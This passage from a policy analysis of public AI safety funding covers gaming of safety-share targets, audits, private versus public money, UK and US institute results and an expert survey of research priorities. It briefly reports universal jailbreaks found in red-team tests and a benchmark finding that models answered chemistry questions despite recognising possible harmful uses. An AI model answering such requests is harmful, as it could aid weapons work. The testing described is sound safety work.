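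The safety share is 22%. If an official raises the weight of the dual-purpose interpretability grant to 100%, the amount of the grant counted as safety spending rises from $8m to $20m, and the share rises to 34%. The government then meets a one-third target without any change in the research. A stricter official who weighted the grant at 0% would lower the share to 14%.

The share could also reach 34% if the computing centre's managers added a $1m safety project and persuaded the government to raise the centre's weight to 40%, which would earn $12m of credit. Reclassifying the centre as general computing would shrink the base to $70m and lift the original share to 31%.

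Crediting only the part of a project that pays for safety would stop the second trick. Weikmans and colleagues note that a group of development banks counts adaptation finance this way. The computing centre would then count for $1m. This method is harder to apply when a single experiment serves both safety and capabilities, as in the interpretability grant, so some fixed weight may be unavoidable there. The government could at least publish the share without any partial credit, which is 10% in this example, alongside the 22%.

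### Publishing, auditing and missing the target

A useful public list would give each grant's recipient, amount and weight, with a sentence or two explaining the weight. This is feasible for AI research, since the American grants in the AI Index average fewer than 2,000 a year. For secret work, the government could publish a total and let auditors with security clearance see the details.

The auditors should have no stake in the result. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* describes reviewers of the Rio markers who have no responsibility for meeting their governments' climate finance targets and don't answer to anyone who does. For AI, auditors could concentrate on credited grants, because an agency trying to reach a target has little reason to leave safety projects out. That would take much less work than measuring a classifier's specificity. If auditors drew a random sample of 100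 credited grants and rejected 33, the true rejection rate would probably be between 24% and 42%. They should check the largest grants separately.

Deciding what should happen when an agency misses the target is harder. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Special Report No 09/2022* (2022), finance ministers asked the Commission to identify measures for cases of insufficient progress, nine years after EU leaders had agreed on the first climate target. One such measure could be adding any shortfall to the next year's target. The government with the five grants is $11.3m short of a third, so on another $100m budget it would owe $44.7m. After two or three years of shortfalls, it could owe more than it could spend sensibly.

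Heavier penalties also make relabelling more tempting. Earlier research that Weikmans and colleagues cite found a relationship between how much donors exaggerated their climate aid and the political pressure they faced at home. A milder rule would require a minister to explain the shortfall to the legislature and publish a plan for closing it. This would give officials less reason to cheat, but a government that doesn't mind the embarrassment could ignore it.

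### Three ways to impose the share

#### A share of each agency's budget

The main advantage of giving every agency the same share is that each has a target to meet and someone accountable if it misses. Every agency would also have to learn how AI fails in its own field. Medical researchers, for example, may understand the dangers of a diagnostic system better than a central safety institute does.

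A uniform share fits some agencies badly. Under the fiscal 2026 budget request, a one-third share would be $249m for the National Institutes of Health and only $18m for NIST, whose testers probably have more relevant expertise. The Institutes could meet much of their quota by relabelling ordinary testing of medical AI as safety research. In a year with few good safety proposals, they would also have to fund weak ones and turn down better medical projects.

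The EU sets different climate spending targets for different programmes, since a single share would not suit them all. For 2021–2027 it set targets of 35% for its research programme and 60% for the infrastructure fund that includes railways. Separate shares would suit AI agencies better too, but each agency would lobby for a low one.

#### A share of the national total

A national share lets the government put the money where the best safety researchers are. NIST and the National Science Foundation could spend far more than a third of their AI funding on safety, while the National Institutes of Health spent less. If one agency had a poor year, another could make up for it, so there would be less pressure to fund bad projects.

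The drawback of a national share is that no single agency has to act. Each would prefer the others to give up their existing work, and in the United States several congressional committees write the agencies' budgets separately. Somebody would need the authority to divide the target among agencies, which might turn it back into a set of agency shares. A national share also rewards relabelling one large programme, as happened with income support for farmers in the EU. It would probably work better in Britain, where a single department oversees both UKRI and the AI Security Institute.

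#### A safety component in every large grant

A government could instead require the recipient of every large AI grant to spend part of the money on safety. Safety researchers would then work alongside the people building a system, with access to its data and computing power, and could find problems early enough to change the design. Safety funding would also grow automatically with spending on large projects.

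In the invented portfolio, a 10% requirement for grants of $20m or more would produce $8m of safety work. But it would split the money among the interpretability team, the cancer researchers and the computing centre, and the interpretability team may be the only one that knows much about AI safety. The others might relabel routine quality checks as safety work or hire a consultant to write a report. Applicants could also ask for $19.9m to stay below the threshold. And the requirement would give nothing to research that doesn't depend on a large project, such as theoretical work on how to oversee future systems.

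Exempting projects with no plausible safety question would restore some flexibility, although reviewers would have to judge every request. The government could also choose not to count the safety work required of large projects toward any national share. The projects would still have to do that work, but officials would have no reason to exaggerate how much of it was safety research.

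## What the ratio tells a policymaker

Even a perfectly audited safety share is useful only if raising it makes harm from AI less likely. That depends on what the safety money achieves and whether the rest of the public budget makes AI more dangerous. It also depends on companies, which spend far more on AI than governments do.

### Private money and the combined ratio

According to Stanford HAI's figures, private investors put about 14 times as much into American AI in 2025 alone as the US government awarded from 2013 to 2024. Even if a third of the public money went to safety, that third would still be a tiny part of all AI spending.

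| Public money | Private money | One third of the public money | Share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards in 2024, $5.86bn | 2024, $109.1bn | $1.95bn | 1.7% |
| Awards in 2024, $5.86bn | 2025, $285.9bn | $1.95bn | 0.7% |
| All awards 2013–2024, $20.4bn | 2025, $285.9bn | $6.8bn | 2.2% |

The last row makes public spending look relatively larger than it is because it compares twelve years of awards with one year of investment, but the ratio is still only about 2%.

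If US agencies now give 2% of their awards to safety, raising that to a third would add about $1.84bn a year. This increase would have raised safety's share of the combined total by 1.6 percentage points at the 2024 level of private investment, but by only 0.6 points at the 2025 level. Companies could achieve the same 0.6-point rise by moving about $1 in every $156 of their investment to safety.

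Private investment pays for much besides research, including data centres and marketing, so this comparison exaggerates the private lead in research. But even if only a fifth of the $285.9bn went to research, a third of the public awards would be about 3% of the combined total.

An advocate of public funding can reply that the combined ratio is the wrong measure. An extra $1.84bn would be nearly 30 times the most generous count of American public spending on AI safety research for fiscal 2026, so it could transform that research even though the combined ratio would hardly move.

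### What public money can buy

CSIS describes public and private research as complements, because companies build on knowledge that public funding produces. The best argument for public money in safety research is that a company has little reason to pay for evidence that it should delay its product. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but companies can limit these firms' access or stop using them, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación. A publicly funded tester doesn't need the company's money to survive. For this reason, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers.

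A centre that is independent of companies can still face pressure from politicians. The same Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), said that officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

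Public money can also make results open, but doesn't guarantee it. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began to ask why. Some of its work is still public. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale found that models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use. The finding is useful, but it came from a company's release and not from a government report on particular models.

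The UK's AI Security Institute has become more open. Until late 2025 it shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 its blog carried evaluations of named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, but there is much less reason to withhold that account once the company has fixed the flaw.

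### From spending to results

Nobody has measured how much an additional dollar of safety research reduces risk, but the UK institute's record shows what a large testing budget has produced.

The link from spending to findings is fairly clear. The institute tested more than 30 advanced models in two years, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025). It also published a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and released free testing tools that governments, companies and academics use.

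There is also some evidence that vulnerabilities get fixed. The institute's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits the institute with helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used.

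The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. But the comparison covers only two models and certain kinds of request, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Companies also have their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, so some of the improvement would have happened without public testers. The institute could make its contribution much clearer by publishing whether the company already knew about each flaw and how long the fix took.

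Evidence of an effect on policy is weaker. Beaumont mentions exercises and briefings that helped officials prepare for new AI capabilities, but gives no example of a decision that changed as a result. Better examples may be secret. He is also a director listing his own organisation's achievements, so he is unlikely to dwell on work that led nowhere.

A safety share calculated from appropriations does not measure results, as the American centre's recent history shows. The centre's funding has stayed at $10m a year, but in 2026 it stopped publishing its reports and lost two directors. The first was fired within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

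### How quickly the field can absorb money

Safety research needs skilled people, computing power and access to advanced models. A government can't expand all of these at the same speed.

Recruiting researchers takes time. The UK institute had just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and now has more than 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many after two years. If American safety spending grew that fast from the high count of $64m, it would take about five years to reach a third of the fiscal 2026 research request. Growing at this rate may be harder for the whole field than for one institute, which can hire people who already work on safety elsewhere.

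Computing is easier to buy, and some tests need a lot of it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's view that cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". For example, if a tester stops an AI agent after an hour, a cyber attack that would have succeeded after ten hours looks like a failure. Extra money could therefore improve the tests even without more staff.

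Governments may not be able to buy access to models at all. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* explains that the UK institute relied on non-public tools and details of safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied voluntarily. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to trusted partners, if the model's cyber abilities meet a classified threshold. A law requiring access could do more for public testing than a larger budget, and would cost much less.

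#### What experts would do with $10m

The best evidence on where money could help is a survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They divided reliability and security research into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of those they knew, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Respondents rated importance by whether solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10bn of economic damage). They rated tractability by whether an extra $10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

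The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. The table gives the six highest scores, with the number of people who rated each area in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
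| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The exact ranking means little. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and most areas received just a few ratings. If one person had given the top area a 3 for importance instead of a 5, it would have fallen to sixth place. O'Brien and colleagues also recruited mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, and they may tend to think their own subject deserves more money. The broad pattern is more believable. Respondents rated testing and monitoring highly and theoretical work on how deep learning functions poorly, and 52 of the 53 named at least one area as both important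 and tractable.

The survey supports a substantial increase in funding, but a much smaller one than the one-third proposal would require. Thirteen areas averaged at least 4 on both questions. Giving each of them $10m over two years would cost $65m a year, about as much as the high count of American safety spending. Even funding all 105 areas at that rate would cost $525m a year, compared with $941m for a third of the federal research request.

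However, O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask whether a second $10m would be wasted, and some important problems probably need far more than $10m. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. The security of the software and hardware supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00. The researchers suggest that governments are well placed to make the large, long-term investments this work needs. The survey therefore can't set an upper limit on useful spending, but it gives a government good reason to increase spending in stages and see what each stage achieves.

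### When the ratio improves for bad reasons

A government can raise its safety share without doing more safety work, either by relabelling grants as safety research or by cutting its other AI spending. The table uses CAISI's $10m as the measure of American safety spending. The first two rows are real budget figures and the last two are invented.

| Case | Safety ($m) | All AI research ($m) | Safety share |
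|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 estimate | 10 | 4,191 | 0.24% |
| Fiscal 2026 request | 10 | 2,823 | 0.35% |
| Nearly all other AI research cut | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Safety doubles while the total triples | 20 | 12,574 | 0.16% |

The safety share rises by almost half between the first two rows, although safety spending doesn't change. In the third row, the government meets the one-third target by ending almost all its other AI research. In the last, it does twice as much safety work, but the safety share falls by a third.

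The cuts could even reduce safety research while the published share goes up. The National Science Foundation's AI budget falls from $890m to $517m between the first two rows, and some of that money pays for safety work under ordinary grants. If safety work receives 5% of the budget (the same assumption as in the earlier American totals), the cut removes about $19m of safety research, almost twice CAISI's whole budget. Total safety spending would fall by a third, from about $54m to $36m, but a share that counted only CAISI would rise.

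Some people would welcome the cuts anyway, because they think slower AI progress gives everyone more time to prepare. That argument works only if the cancelled research was speeding up dangerous AI.

### Does public capability research add danger?

Much public investment in AI probably adds very little to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models. The agencies for health, farming and veterans account for 39% of the fiscal 2025 estimate, and a better way to predict crop disease does almost nothing to advance those models. Leaving these agencies out of the total would raise CAISI's share from 0.24% to 0.39%. The typical federal AI grant, at about $304,000, is also far too small to train such a model, and private companies do most of that work.

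That exclusion goes too far in some cases, since AI that helps biologists design a medicine might also help someone design a pathogen. Research that looks remote today can also matter later, as early publicly funded work on neural networks did. A policymaker can reasonably ignore most small university grants over a three-year horizon, but not over a thirty-year one.

Public computing is harder to dismiss, because a government that lends its machines to a developer can directly help it build a more capable model. Stanford HAI counts large state-backed clusters of the kind used to train advanced models. By 2025, China had 85, Europe and Central Asia had 44 (up from three in 2018), and North America had 41. Private clusters still provide most of the world's large-scale AI computing.

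Researchers can also use public supercomputers to make AI safer. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5bn of public computing. Whether a public supercomputer adds danger depends on who uses it and for what, so records of its use would be more informative than its price.

Defence is a different kind of exception, because military AI can be dangerous without being at the frontier. An unreliable targeting system could kill people even if it used a ten-year-old method. The Department of Defense accounted for about $3.4bn, or 73%, of the $4.6bn that the US government spent on AI through contracts and other transactions from 2013 to 2024. Some of that surely paid for harmless office software. But leaving out defence because it isn't frontier research would exclude some of the public spending most likely to cause direct harm.

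A selective comparison can also make a government look much more cautious than it is. A minister could claim to spend three pounds on safety for every pound on capability by comparing the £415m for "AI Security" in the October 2026 British package with the £140m that techUK lists for "Sovereign AI", and leaving out the whole public computing programme.

### Other measures, and the questions they answer

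The safety share is a reasonable measure of how a government divides its AI money, but other measures are better for judging whether public safety work is adequate. The table gives the best available figure for each, using British data because the UK institute publishes more about its resources than the American centre does.

| Measure | Question it answers | British figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
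| Safety share | How does the government divide its AI money? | 6% to 21% | Changes when other spending changes |
| Absolute spending | Can public bodies afford the planned work? | £66m a year for the institute | Doesn't measure results |
| Technical staff | Are there enough people to do it? | More than 100 | Ignores skill and turnover |
| Computing for public testers | Can they run large enough tests? | Priority access to over £1.5bn of computing | Access isn't the same as use |
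| Share of new frontier models tested | Are public testers keeping up with companies? | Over 30 models in two years; share not published | Ignores how thorough the tests are |
| Results | Did the work prevent harm or change a decision? | Dozens of flaws found in tests with two companies | Hard to attribute and easy to inflate |

Absolute spending and staff numbers are most useful when compared with a plan, such as NIST's list of extra posts for CAISI. For computing, the best figures would be the hours testers received and the hours they requested but were refused. The value of the machines matters much less, since other researchers use them too.

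The share of new frontier models that public testers examine before release may be the most valuable missing number. To publish it, a government would first have to define a frontier model. The American definition of a "covered" model is classified, so outsiders can't calculate the share. Testers could also raise the share by making each test shorter, but that would be a mistake. The researcher Sayash Kapoor, quoted in La Nación, points out that a test that checks only whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a serious error the agent made along the way.

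Results are closest to what the public wants from safety spending, but raw counts of them can mislead. Beaumont reports dozens of vulnerabilities from the work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan. The second exercise was probably not a thousand times as valuable, because a single flaw that lets a novice get instructions for a biological weapon matters more than thousands of ways to make a shopping assistant misbehave. A useful record would therefore give each flaw's severity and whether the company fixed it.
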